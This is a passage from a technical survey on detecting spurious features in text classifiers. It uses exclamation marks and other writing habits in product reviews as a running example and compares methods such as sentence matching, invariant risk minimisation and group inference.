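| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 66.9 | 63.1 | 57.5 |

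The BoolQ result is the most worrying. Answering a question about a passage should require reading it, but BERT scored less than four points higher with the full text than with a jumble of stop words.

Liusie and colleagues say that shuffled stop words should have no causal relationship with the label, but that claim is too strong for sentiment. The standard list they used includes "not", "no" and "too", which people use to complain that something is "too small" or does "not" work. Shuffling also leaves the number of stop words unchanged, so BERT could still tell long reviews from short ones. The test shows that common words and length together predict the label, but more work is needed to tell which of them are spurious.

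It also doesn't show that a model with access to the full text would use them. Liusie and colleagues trained BERT on full IMDB reviews and tested it on shuffled stop words, where its accuracy was 57.7 percent. A model with the same design but no pretraining on general text reached 60.0 percent. On tweets, the predictions of the model without pretraining clearly followed the stop-word pattern of the film reviews, while BERT's followed it only mildly.

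The same idea works for punctuation. An analyst could delete every letter and digit from the Amazon reviews, so that "Broke after two days!!!" becomes "!!!", and train a model on what remains. Comparing its accuracy on known and new reviewers would help show whether punctuation mostly identifies people.

### Measuring style

Lists of single words represent style badly, because a habit such as writing long, formal sentences is spread over the whole text. An analyst can measure such habits numerically and test them in the same way as words, for example by comparing texts above and below the median. Each measure misses different things, and topic affects every measure.

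Length and punctuation are the easiest candidate features to count. Longer reviews have more room for exclamation marks, so it makes sense to use a rate, such as marks per 100 words. But rates are erratic in short texts ("Great!" has 100 marks per 100 words), and they don't distinguish a delighted "!!!" from a furious one. Length may also vary with topic. If people write more about novels than about phone cables, length partly indicates the product.

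Function words are useful because everyone needs them, whatever the subject. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), a benchmark for measures of style, counts 390 function words and 69 phrases such as "instead of". These counts miss spelling, punctuation and the choice of other words, and a short review contains too few function words to give a stable rate. Topic also affects the counts, since a review of a novel will probably use "she" and "who" more often than a review of a cable. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) describes a study by Mikros and Argiri, who examined several style measures that were neutral in theory and found that many correlated with topic.

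A formality score places a text on a scale from casual to formal. Some scores use a formula in which nouns and prepositions raise the score and pronouns and verbs lower it. Others come from a classifier trained on formal and informal examples. A single score doesn't show whether slang, missing capitals or something else made a text look casual. A classifier can also learn topic instead of formality. If its formal examples are contracts and its informal ones are chats about football, it will treat the word "football" as informal.

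Topic can account for nearly all of a style classifier's apparent success. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, trained RoBERTa to tell two English translations of the Bible apart while controlling how many passages the translations had in common. Their measure of overlap is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{I(C;S)}{H(S)}$$

where $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about which translation a text comes from, and $I(C;S)$ is how much of that uncertainty disappears once we know the passage. At $\alpha = 0$, each passage appears in only one translation, so the passage gives away the answer. At $\alpha = 1$, every passage appears in both. The table shows accuracy in percent:

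| Overlap in training | Tested with no overlap | Tested with full overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None ($\alpha = 0$) | 94.9 | 55.3 |
| Partial ($\alpha = 0.4$) | 84.2 | 75.5 |
| Full ($\alpha = 1$) | 87.4 | 86.7 |

The classifier trained without overlap looks best in an ordinary test but is barely better than guessing when the content no longer helps. These results come from one model and one very unusual book, so the size of the drop may be different for reviews. But people rarely write the same review in two styles, so a style classifier trained on ordinary text will usually be closer to the first row than the last.

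Embeddings trained to recognise authors can pick up writing habits that nobody thought to count. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text. Training usually moves the embeddings of texts by the same author closer together and those of texts by different authors further apart. Since authors also have favourite subjects, the embeddings may encode topic too.

Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, reduced this problem by using the conversation as a stand-in for topic. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) explains that they trained on sets of three texts. Two were by the same author but from different conversations, and the third was by someone else but from the same conversation as one of the first two. A model that relied on topic would tend to group the wrong pair. The resulting embeddings depended less on content than those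 trained with no control or with a broader control for domain.

*STEB* shows how differently these measures behave. The first score in the table is for finding other texts by the same author. It would be 100 if a correct text always came first in the list and 50 if it always came second. The other score is for ordering texts by style, and some of its tests include a misleading text on the same topic.

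| Measure | Finding the author | Ordering by style |
|---|---|---|
| LUAR-CRUD (embedding trained on authors) | 77.6 | 19.8 |
| StyleDistance (embedding trained to ignore content) | 49.6 | 44.0 |
| Weighted counts of short sequences | 51.0 | 13.7 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 (embedding of meaning) | 49.0 | 14.6 |
| Function words | 43.1 | 14.5 |
| Surface and part-of-speech features | 39.5 | 25.9 |

An embedding designed to capture meaning finds authors better than function words do. This suggests that topic helps a good deal in the author tests, where Rivera Soto and colleagues acknowledge that topic and authorship may correlate. LUAR-CRUD is by far the best at finding authors but does much worse than StyleDistance at ordering texts by style, so a good author detector isn't necessarily a good measure of style.

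Author embeddings can measure style more than topic. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) compared six style embeddings and found that they capture overlapping features. One of them, SADIRI, correlated almost perfectly with StyleDistance, which suggests that style dominates its main dimensions. Author embeddings can still capture some topic, though. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) argues that a single network typically mixes style with content, and uses separate networks for the two.

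The bigger drawback of author embeddings for finding spurious features is that they don't identify specific features. If an embedding predicts ratings, the analyst learns only that something about the writers predicts them, which was already likely given the groups. The analyst can then cluster the reviews by embedding and read a few from each cluster, or check which simple counts correlate with the embedding. Either may reveal a feature that a program can measure, such as the number of exclamation marks.

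### Estimating a word's effect by matching sentences

With a list of candidates, an analyst could simply judge each one by hand. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, automate part of this work. They call a correlation genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in assigning the label, and spurious otherwise. Their method has six steps:

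1. Train a simple classifier on word counts and select the words with the largest weights.
2. For each sentence containing a selected word, take up to five words on either side of it and represent this context with BERT.
3. Find the most similar context in which a different word appears.
4. Compare the labels of the two sentences, and average the differences over all sentences containing the word.
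5. Ask people to mark a few hundred words as spurious or genuine, and train a second classifier to predict these judgments from the results of the matching.
6. Remove words from the original classifier, starting with those most likely to be spurious.

If a positive sentence has label 1 and a negative one has label −1, the average difference for word $w$ is

$$\tau_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s \text{ containing } w} (y_s - y_{s^*})$$

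where $s^*$ is the best match for sentence $s$ and $N$ is the number of sentences. In one example, a positive sentence beginning "it's refreshing to see a movie" matches a negative one beginning "it's rare to see a movie", a difference of 2. In another, "under the direction of spielberg" matches "under the direction of kevin", and both sentences are positive, so the difference is 0. If most matches are like these, "refreshing" will have a large average and "spielberg" a small one.

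Good matches are often hard to find, and a poor match can have a different label for many reasons. Wang and Culotta found that "spielberg" and several genuine words had similar average differences, but the contexts matched more closely for the genuine words. So they gave the second classifier measures of match quality as well as the average difference. On the film reviews, match quality had a larger weight (1.3) than the average difference (0.8).

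They tested the method on 10,662 sentences from film reviews, which they call IMDB, and 20,232 sentences from reviews in Amazon's Kindle store. *AUC* here is the chance that the second classifier ranks a random spurious word as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| | IMDB | Kindle |
|---|---|---|
| Words people judged spurious | 90 | 119 |
| Words people judged genuine | 174 | 100 |
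| AUC, trained on words from the same dataset | 0.776 | 0.657 |
| AUC, trained on words from the other dataset | 0.741 | 0.699 |

The second classifier is unreliable, especially on Kindle reviews, but it works about as well on a new dataset as on the one it was trained on. One set of hand-labelled words might therefore be enough for several collections of reviews.

Wang and Culotta then measured the effect of removing suspicious words on two groups of sentences: a minority group, where the spurious word points to the wrong label (as in a negative sentence containing "spielberg"), and a majority group, where it points to the right one. Removing words improved performance on the minority group by up to 20 percent on IMDB and 30 percent on Kindle, but reduced it on the majority group by about 20 percent in both datasets. Because the majority group was larger, performance on the two groups combined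 fell gradually. Removing spurious words is therefore worthwhile only if you expect minority cases to become more common or consider mistakes on them especially serious.

The method also isn't designed for stylistic features. Swapping one word for another doesn't make sense for review length or the rate of function words. It could work for "!!", by matching "Works great!!" with "Works great." But any difference in rating could come from the reviewers rather than the exclamation marks, so both sentences should be by the same reviewer.

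### Watching a word's neighbours change during training

Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, look for spurious words by examining how each word's *neighbours* change when a pretrained language model is trained on a labelled task. The pretrained model represents related words by similar lists of numbers, and a word's neighbours are the words whose lists are similar to its own. Before the training on the labelled task, the neighbours of "movie" include "film" and "music".

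One experiment created a known spurious feature by training RoBERTa on Amazon reviews selected so that every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative. After training, the model represented these two neutral nouns similarly to words of praise and criticism. The neighbours of "book" included "perfect" and "remarkable", and those of "movie" included "disappointing" and "flawed".

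Their *spurious score* measures the size of this change. It takes the word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after training, asks a reference classifier how positive each neighbour is, and averages the absolute differences:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left| f^*(\mathcal{N}_i^{\text{before}}) - f^*(\mathcal{N}_i^{\text{after}}) \right|$$

where $K = 100$, $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the $i$-th neighbour and $f^*$ is the reference classifier. The score for "movie" was 67.4 after training on the selected reviews and 0.09 after training on a random sample. For "film", which they hadn't tied to a label, it was 0.03 in both cases.

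Finding real spurious words is harder, because there is no unbiased data for training a reference classifier. Chew and colleagues used the possibly biased model itself as the reference. Human annotators agreed that six of the ten highest-scoring words on SST were spurious. They agreed on five of ten for both the Amazon reviews and Jigsaw, a set of comments labelled for toxicity. The top word in Jigsaw was "Canada". Its neighbours were other countries before training, but included "stupid" and "hypocrisy" afterwards.

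Unlike matching, this approach needs no hand-labelled words, and it gives some evidence that the model has picked up the link. People still have to check the results, because about half of the top words are false alarms. The approach also examines words one at a time, so it could handle a short string such as "!!" but not length or formality.

Annotators confirmed "not" as one of the spurious words in SST. This seems odd, because no one could reliably judge reviews without noticing the difference between "good" and "not good". Researchers disagree about whether to call such a word spurious.

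### Three views of what makes a feature spurious

Gardner and colleagues take the broadest view, arguing that every correlation between a single simple feature and the label in a language understanding task is spurious, including the one between "amazing" and positive reviews. They reason that context can always reverse a word's contribution, as in "amazing that anyone bought this". A fair test of understanding should therefore make every label equally likely given any one word.

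They concede that the link with "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to classify film reviews accurately. It's a problem if the goal is to test whether a machine understands how people express sentiment. So their definition is better suited to designing tests of understanding than to predicting ratings.

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) shows that a feature can correlate with the label without affecting it, and vice versa. He uses a toy grammar whose sentences have three parts, such as "the pizza", "was" and "delicious". Only the second and third parts determine whether the sentence is positive.

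Suppose 40 percent of sentences praise pizza, 40 percent criticise sushi, 10 percent criticise pizza and 10 percent praise sushi. Then 80 percent of the sentences about pizza are positive, compared with 20 percent of those about sushi, so the food correlates with the sentiment label. But the label is *invariant* to the food, meaning that swapping one food for the other in a sentence never changes its correct label.

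The reverse can happen too. Suppose these four kinds of sentence are equally common:

| | "delicious" | "disappointing" |
|---|---|---|
| "was" | positive | negative |
| "wasn't" | negative | positive |

Half of the sentences with "delicious" are positive, and the same is true of each of the other words. No single word correlates with the label, so a search based on word counts would find nothing, even though changing any one of these words reverses the label.

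Eisenstein also shows that this balance depends on a coincidence. If people negate slightly less than half the time, "delicious" will correlate with praise, and no one would call that a bias in the data. A realistic grammar would need many more such coincidences. He concludes that nearly every word will correlate with the label, and that only knowledge of the task can identify the correlations that threaten robustness. These are the correlations, like the one with pizza, where the label is invariant to the feature.

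Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, divide spurious features into two kinds. They ask how often removing a feature would change the label and how often adding it would produce the label:

$$\text{PN} = P(\text{label changes if we change the feature} \mid \text{feature present, label } y)$$

$$\text{PS} = P(\text{label becomes } y \text{ if we add the feature} \mid \text{feature absent, label not } y)$$

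PN is the *probability of necessity* and PS is the *probability of sufficiency*. If removing "not" from ten negative reviews would make seven positive, PN is 0.7. If adding "not" to ten positive reviews would make only two negative, PS is 0.2. Both would be zero for a film title such as "Titanic".

Joshi and colleagues call any feature with low sufficiency spurious. If its necessity is also low, as with "Titanic", the feature is irrelevant, and a model should ignore it. If its necessity is high, as with "not", a model should use it in combination with other words. This is why annotators could reasonably mark "not" as spurious even though a classifier without it would make serious mistakes.

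The two kinds of feature also behave differently in experiments. Joshi and colleagues tested one of each on MultiNLI. Their irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to sentence pairs so that it correlated with the neutral label. Their necessary feature was word overlap between the two sentences, since changing shared words often changes whether one sentence follows from the other. For each feature, they balanced the labels, trained RoBERTa on pairs with the feature and tested it on pairs without it. Accuracy was about the same with and without "!!", but it dropped sharply on pairs without word overlap, especially those where the second sentence follows from the first. Deleting overlap from the model's internal representation also greatly reduced accuracy, whereas deleting "!!" made little difference.

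The experiment inserted exclamation marks without regard to what the sentences meant, so the results only show how a model behaves when the marks are irrelevant. Exclamation marks that reviewers write themselves may still be relevant.

### Applying the three views to exclamation marks

Two reviewers might both write "Works great!!" about a kettle. Reviewer H uses exclamation marks only for products worth five stars, while Reviewer J uses them in every review, including complaints about late parcels.

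Gardner and colleagues would count the link between exclamation marks and ratings as spurious for both reviewers, because in their view no single feature should reveal the label. For Joshi and colleagues, the answer depends on the reviewer. The marks have some necessity for H, whose sentence would more likely come from a four-star review without them, but none for J. An average over the two reviewers would therefore describe neither. Sufficiency is low for both, because adding "!!" to "Broke after two days" doesn't turn it into praise.

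Invariance takes more care to apply, because it depends on where the label comes from. If someone else reads each review and labels its sentiment, the text determines the label, and we can ask whether removing the exclamation marks would change the reader's choice. But a star rating comes from the reviewer, who usually has an opinion before writing anything. Deleting punctuation can't change the rating H has already given. Eisenstein notes that in such cases we can instead ask whether the feature would change if the label did. H would have left out the exclamation marks if the kettle had been mediocre, while J would have used them anyway.

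Joshi and colleagues' causal model also covers J's case. In their model, a common cause, such as the person who writes the review, influences both the words and the label. The between-group association in the example of reviewers A and B comes from such a common cause.

The text of a single review isn't enough for a model to determine whether H or J wrote it. In a rating predictor for new customers, it makes sense to treat exclamation marks as spurious and expect that removing them will reduce accuracy somewhat on people like H. The decision is easier for dialect in abuse detection. Rewriting a harmless comment in another dialect doesn't make it abusive, so dialect is spurious under all three views.

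### Questions to ask about each candidate

Most candidates can be sorted by answering a few questions, and it helps to write the answers down before looking at what a model does with the feature:

1. How many people does the correlation rest on? If most of the reviews with "!!" come from five customers, it may be no more than their habits.
2. Does the correlation remain when the topic is the same? Check exclamation marks among reviews of kettles alone, then among reviews of novels.
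3. What should the label tell its users? Someone predicting J's next rating may want to use J's habits, while a manufacturer comparing products would not.
4. Who or what determines the label? If readers assign it, ask whether they would change it after an edit to the feature. If the writer assigns it, ask whether the writer would have written differently with another opinion.
5. Does the feature change the meaning of other words? If it does, as with "not", a model needs the feature, and deleting it will do damage.
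6. Can you think of a plausible group for whom the feature goes with the opposite label? Angry customers who write "!!!" are easy to imagine, but customers who use "excellent" as an insult are not.
7. Can a program measure the feature in a short text? If not, later tests of it will be hard to interpret.

For exclamation marks, the answer to the fourth question differs between H and J. We can settle it by comparing how the marks relate to ratings within each person's reviews, but not by judging the feature in general. If nobody can think of a good candidate, a language model can suggest some, and the same questions apply to its suggestions.

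## Comparing groups to find features whose effect changes

If a candidate feature's effect changes a lot between natural groups, that is some evidence that the feature is spurious. For example, if the word "excellent" helps determine a rating, it should go with high ratings for nearly every reviewer. But exclamation marks may accompany high ratings without helping determine them, and then the link may be strong for one reviewer, absent for another and reversed for a third.

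*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, applies the same idea to hospitals, time periods and groups of users, known in this literature as *environments*. The useful feature has the same relation to the label in every environment, while the shortcut's relation to the label varies in strength. An analyst can check candidate features for this variation one at a time with ordinary statistics, or train a model to look for it without a list of candidates.

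### Estimating the effect for one reviewer

A simple measure of a feature's effect is the share of positive reviews among those with the feature, minus the share among those without it. For reviewer $i$, call these shares $\hat{p}_{i1}$ and $\hat{p}_{i0}$, and the numbers of reviews behind them $n_{i1}$ and $n_{i0}$. The estimated effect and its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate, are

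$$\hat{d}_i = \hat{p}_{i1} - \hat{p}_{i0}, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}_{i1}(1-\hat{p}_{i1})}{n_{i1}} + \frac{\hat{p}_{i0}(1-\hat{p}_{i0})}{n_{i0}}}$$

Each reviewer in the Amazon test set has 75 reviews. If exclamation marks split them evenly and about half of each part is positive, then

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{37.5} + \frac{0.25}{37.5}} \approx 0.12$$

A 95 percent interval extends about 0.23 in either direction, so if the estimated effect is 0.10, the true effect could plausibly be anything from -0.13 to 0.33. If the split is uneven, with 10 reviews on one side and 65 on the other, the interval widens to 0.33 in either direction.

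Looking at reviewers one by one would therefore be misleading. If exclamation marks had a true effect of exactly 0.10 for everyone, chance would still make the estimate negative for about 19 percent of reviewers. Among 1,252 reviewers with 75 reviews each, the link would falsely appear to reverse for about 240.

### Pooling the estimates

A *random-effects model* separates real differences between reviewers from chance. It treats each estimate as a sum of three parts:

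$$\hat{d}_i = \mu + u_i + e_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the average effect, $u_i$ is how far reviewer $i$'s true effect lies from that average, and $e_i$ is the chance error, whose typical size is $s_i$. The typical size of $u_i$ is the spread $\tau$. A simple way to fit the model is as follows:

1. Estimate the effect and its standard error for every reviewer who has enough reviews with and without the feature.
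2. Compute the variance of the estimates and subtract the average of the squared standard errors. The remainder is an estimate of $\tau^2$ (or zero, if the remainder is negative).
3. Average the estimates, giving each one the weight $1/(s_i^2 + \tau^2)$ so that imprecise estimates count for less.
4. Read off the average effect $\mu$ and the spread $\tau$.

The table shows two invented features, each measured on 100 reviewers with a standard error of 0.115:

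| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation of the estimates | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Spread $\tau$ after removing chance | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Reviewers with a negative true effect | 0.1% | 27% |

The two features have the same average effect, so an analysis that ignored how the effect varies across reviewers would treat them alike. Chance explains nearly all the variation in the first feature's effect. The second feature goes with negative reviews for about a quarter of reviewers, so a model that relies on it will probably make mistakes on reviews from many new customers.

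The number of reviewers limits how small a spread the method can detect. A spread below about 0.06 is hard to distinguish from zero with 100 reviewers, and one below about 0.03 is hard to distinguish with 1,252. The last row of the table assumes that true effects follow a bell curve. If a few reviewers used exclamation marks only in complaints, the curve would describe them poorly, so it makes sense to plot the individual estimates too.

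Differences in leniency can create a spread of their own. If exclamation marks double the odds of a positive review, they raise the share from 50 to 67 percent for a critical reviewer, but only from 90 to 95 percent for a generous one. The analyst can avoid this problem by using the logarithm of the odds ratio instead of the difference in shares, or by fitting all the reviews at once:

$$\log \frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} = (\alpha + a_i) + (\beta + b_i)\,S$$

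In this regression, $a_i$ is the reviewer's general leniency and $b_i$ is how much the effect of exclamation marks differs for that reviewer. The spread of $b_i$ matters most here because it measures how much the effect varies between reviewers. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) analyses models in which groups differ only by a general shift, like $a_i$. If such a model predicts well, the fitted spread of its shifts indicates how much variation between groups remains after accounting for the text. That would help an analyst measure leniency, but a model without $b_i$ can't show that the effect of exclamation marks differs between reviewers.

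### Reading the average and the spread

The analysis leaves out some of the most important reviewers. Reviewer J uses exclamation marks in every review, so the analysis can't estimate their effect on J's ratings. The analyst should report how many reviewers it excludes for this reason and how their ratings compare with everyone else's.

A feature can also be a shortcut when its average effect and spread are both zero, as with reviewers A and B in the earlier example. To find such a between-group association, the analyst has to compare the average effect within reviewers, which is zero for A and B, with the effect in the ungrouped data, which is 21 percentage points.

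A large spread also doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. "Cheap" might be praise from someone who wants a bargain and criticism from someone who wants a kettle to last, but it helps determine the rating in both cases. A genuine feature's effect can also vary because people review different products. One check is to repeat the analysis within a single product category. Another is to run it on clearly genuine words, such as "excellent" and "refund". If the effect of exclamation marks varies no more than the effects of these words, the spread is weak evidence that exclamation marks are spurious.

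### Training a model to use stable features

These calculations require a feature that someone has already named and measured. *Invariant learning* dispenses with the list. It trains a model to find its own representation of the text, in such a way that the representation has the same relation to the label in every group. If $\Phi(X)$ is the representation of text $X$, the condition is

$$P(Y \mid \Phi(X), \text{group } g) = P(Y \mid \Phi(X), \text{group } g') \quad \text{for all } g, g'$$

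Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, describe several methods that approximate this condition by adding a penalty to the training loss. The best known is *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its objective is roughly

$$\min_f \; \sum_g R_g(f) + \lambda \sum_g \left( \frac{d}{dw} R_g(w \cdot f) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2$$

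where $R_g(f)$ is the model's average loss on group $g$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The number $w$ multiplies the model's scores, making it more or less confident. The penalty is zero only if no group would benefit from a small change in confidence.

Suppose a model gives every review with exclamation marks an 80 percent chance of being positive. Two reviewers, K and L, write equally many such reviews, and 95 percent of K's are positive compared with 65 percent of L's, so the model is right on average. More confidence would lower the loss for K and raise it for L. The slopes of the loss as confidence increases are -0.21 for K and 0.21 for L, so they cancel out in standard training and the model doesn't change. IRM squares the slopes before adding them, which gives a penalty of 0.043 for each reviewer. The model can reduce this penalty by relying less on exclamation marks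 and more on words that mean the same thing for both reviewers.

Another method, V-REx, penalises the variance of the loss across groups. This is simpler, but it also penalises a model when its loss is higher on one person's reviews than on another's, which can happen even if the model uses no shortcut.

All of these methods output a classifier, not a feature. To look for the feature, a person could compare that classifier with a model trained in the standard way and read the reviews on which the two disagree most. If most of those reviews contained exclamation marks, that would be a clue that exclamation marks are a spurious feature.

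IRM also did badly in a 2023 study of Amazon, IMDB and Yelp reviews. Liu and colleagues tried it as a baseline but left it out because they could not get results comparable to those of the other methods. They suspect that IRM is unsuited to so many groups. They report no figures for IRM, so it is hard to judge how badly it did.

One possible reason is noise, because the models in that study trained on batches of 16 reviews, and a random batch would rarely contain more than one or two reviews by the same person. In the example of K and L, estimating each slope from a single review would raise the average penalty per reviewer from 0.043 to about 0.31, and nearly all of that penalty would be due to chance. Another possible reason is that reviewers differ in how often they give each rating.

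### When groups provide enough information

Chen and colleagues derive two conditions that groups must meet for invariant learning to remove spurious features. They developed these conditions for groups that an algorithm infers, but suggest the conditions may also be useful for groups that come with the data.

They call the first condition *falsity exposure*. If some function $h$ of the spurious features has the same relation to the label in every group, then $h$ must not predict the label at all:

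$$P(Y \mid h(X_{sp}), g) = P(Y \mid h(X_{sp}), g') \;\text{ for all } g, g' \quad \Rightarrow \quad P(Y \mid h(X_{sp})) = P(Y)$$

$X_{sp}$ stands for the spurious features. If the condition fails, $h$ looks just like a genuine feature. Chen and colleagues prove that the best model under invariant learning will then use $h$ and fail when the correlation changes.

This limit applies to every comparison between groups. Suppose a website asks everyone who gives one or two stars to explain why. Low ratings then come with longer reviews, and the difference is the same for every reviewer, so the average effect of length is large and its spread is zero. When the website stops asking, the link disappears and a model that relied on length gets worse. Comparing reviewers could not have predicted this, however many the data included. Reviewers C and D in the earlier example were a small case of this,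 since exclamation marks made the same difference for both.

A different set of groups might reveal the problem. Comparing reviews from before and after the change would reveal it, as would comparing this website with one that never asked the question. An analyst who has dates, product categories and reviewer identities should therefore try grouping the reviews by each. But if the website has always asked the question and all the data come from it, the analyst can find the problem only by knowing how people wrote the reviews.

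The second condition, *label balance*, requires the labels to be equally common in every group. The reason is easiest to see with a genuine feature. Suppose "works as described" is twice as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, for both A and B. Since 80 percent of A's reviews are positive and 30 percent of B's are, a review by A that contains the phrase is positive with probability

$$\frac{0.8 \cdot 2}{0.8 \cdot 2 + 0.2 \cdot 1} \approx 0.89$$

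The same calculation for B gives 0.46. The phrase means the same thing in both cases, but it violates the invariance condition because A is positive more often. Invariant learning would therefore penalise a model for using it.

Chen and colleagues fix this by weighting examples. Each text with label $y$ in group $g$ gets the weight $P(Y=y)/P(Y=y \mid g)$. A's negative reviews would count 2.25 times and A's positive ones 0.69 times, with the opposite adjustment for B. Both reviewers would then be positive 55 percent of the time, and a review containing the phrase would have a 0.71 probability of being positive for each. The weights depend only on ratings, so computing them doesn't require knowing the spurious feature. They may be unstable for a reviewer with only one or two negative reviews.

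Meeting both conditions still doesn't guarantee success on reviews. Chen and colleagues assume that the genuine and spurious features are unrelated among texts with the same label. That seems doubtful for style. Among five-star reviews, people who use more exclamation marks probably also choose warmer words, so the model may be unable to separate the two.

### Testing one group's classifier on another

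Another approach looks at what goes wrong when a model moves from one group to another. Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2021), in *Predict then Interpolate*, start from the idea that these mistakes show which correlations are unstable. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a separate classifier on each group.
2. Apply each classifier to the other groups, and divide each group's texts into those it gets right and those it gets wrong.
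3. Train the final model with group DRO, using the sets of correct and wrong predictions as its groups.

Product categories make a simple example. Suppose exclamation marks are a very good guide to whether a review of a novel is positive, and a classifier trained on novels uses nothing else. It then labels 100 reviews of kettles, half of them positive:

| | Positive, with marks | Positive, without | Negative, with marks | Negative, without |
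|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier is right | 35 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Classifier is wrong | 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Exclamation marks are associated with positive reviews among the correct predictions and with negative reviews among the mistakes. If the two groups have equal total weight, exclamation marks no longer predict the label. A real classifier would also use words, so its mistakes would include reviews that are simply hard to understand.

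*Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) restates the theory behind this. If the classifier has learned the true relation between features and labels in the group it was trained on, and the labels are equally common, the unstable correlation has one sign among the correct predictions and the opposite sign among the wrong ones. Bao and colleagues prove that some mixture of the two sets removes the correlation. In practice nobody knows the right proportions, so they train the model to do well on the worst possible mixture.

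This method gives an analyst specific reviews to read. To find the feature, the analyst could take the negative kettle reviews and count which words and punctuation marks are more common in the misclassified reviews than in the correctly classified ones. In the table, all 15 misclassified reviews contain exclamation marks, and none of the 35 correctly classified reviews do.

This method needs groups large enough to train a classifier on, which rules out most individual reviewers. Comparing all 1,252 reviewers would also mean testing more than 1.5 million pairs. Product categories are more practical, although they would reveal features whose effect changes between products rather than between people. If exclamation marks have the same effect in reviews of novels and kettles, the second category only adds more data of the same kind, and the mistakes don't show which features are stable.

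### Inferring groups from a model's errors

When the natural groups don't separate texts where a shortcut works from texts where it fails, a model's errors might. Just Train Twice (JTT), the simplest method of this kind, trains a model in the standard way, treats the texts it gets wrong as a minority group, and trains a second model that gives them more weight. EIIL, a method by Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, starts with a reference model that relies on spurious features. It looks for the split of the data into two groups that makes the relation between those features and the label differ most, then applies invariant learning to those groups.

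These groups can fail both conditions that Chen and colleagues derived. On MultiNLI, the ratio of one label to the other was 2.87 in one group that EIIL found and 0.17 in the other, so the labels were far from balanced.

A second problem arises when the data contain more than one spurious feature, as nearly all text does. Suppose exclamation marks point to the right label in 80 percent of reviews and length does in 70 percent, and the two are unrelated among reviews with the same label. A model that uses both will follow the exclamation marks whenever they disagree. If an algorithm splits the reviews into two groups by whether this model is right, exclamation marks will point to the right label in every review in one group and in none in the other. Length will still point to the right label in 70 percent of reviews in each group, so invariant learning will reject exclamation marks and keep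 length. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

To address both problems, they developed SCILL, which forms groups in which the reference model's predictions no longer say anything about the label. It keeps splitting the data by the reference model's score until a statistical test finds little difference between the scores of the two labels within each group. It then applies the label weights. They tested it on images of digits with two spurious features (colour and a patch), and on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words don't reliably indicate that the second sentence follows from the first. The table shows accuracy in percent when they chose models without using the test data:

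| Test | Standard training | EIIL with IRM | SCILL with IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with two spurious features | 50.6 | 50.6 | 62.5 |
| HANS | 64.9 | 65.4 | 69.1 |

EIIL barely improved on standard training in either test. SCILL did better, but its accuracy on the digits remained well below the 75 percent that a model using only the genuine feature could reach. Both parts of SCILL seem to matter, because without the label weights its accuracy fell to 51.0 percent on the digits and 64.3 percent on HANS.

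The HANS result also depended on knowing in advance what kind of shortcut to look for, because the reference model used hand-crafted features of syntax. Someone with a set of reviews and no particular shortcut in mind would have to use an ordinary trained model as the reference. Such a model also uses genuine features, but the theory assumes that the reference model doesn't.

Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, use a second dataset instead of relying on errors alone. Their method, GIC, trains a classifier to divide texts into two or more types. The types should correlate strongly with the label in the training data, but that correlation should be different in the comparison data. The objective is

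$$\max \; I(Y; \hat{A}) + \gamma \, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid \hat{A}) \,\|\, P_{\text{comp}}(Y \mid \hat{A})\big)$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the inferred type, $I$ measures how much it reveals about the label, KL measures how much the relation differs between the two datasets, and $\gamma$ balances the two aims. The comparison data don't need labels, because the method can use a representation of each text in their place.

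For reviews, the comparison set could come from another website or period. A random set of new Amazon reviewers would be less useful because they would probably resemble the known ones. The method assumes that only spurious features have a different relation to the label in the two sets. If the second website attracts stricter customers, even "works great" would predict fewer stars there, and GIC might treat it as spurious.

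The output is a type for each text, such as 0 or 1, with no explanation of what texts of the same type have in common. An analyst can compare word counts between the types, as with the correct and wrong predictions in *Predict then Interpolate*. Han and Zou found that where their method disagreed with human group labels, it tended to put examples with similar meanings together. Grouping texts this way can help with training, but it may make the groups harder to interpret, since one group could combine a topic with a writing style.

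Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, use a biased model's predictions directly as a stand-in for the unknown feature. They train a network on unlabeled images, then add a simple classifier on top, which they expect to pick up mostly the easy, spurious features. They then train a second model to account for what the classifier's predictions leave unexplained. If the method were applied to reviews, those predictions would only be labels such as "positive", so a person reading them would learn which reviews the classifier calls positive but not why.

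### Inferring groups from attributions

*Attributions* score each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it contributed to the prediction. SpRAy, short for Spectral Relevance Analysis, uses them to infer groups. It computes attributions for every example and clusters examples with similar patterns. Each cluster should represent a different way of reaching a prediction. A person then inspects the clusters to decide which ones show a shortcut.

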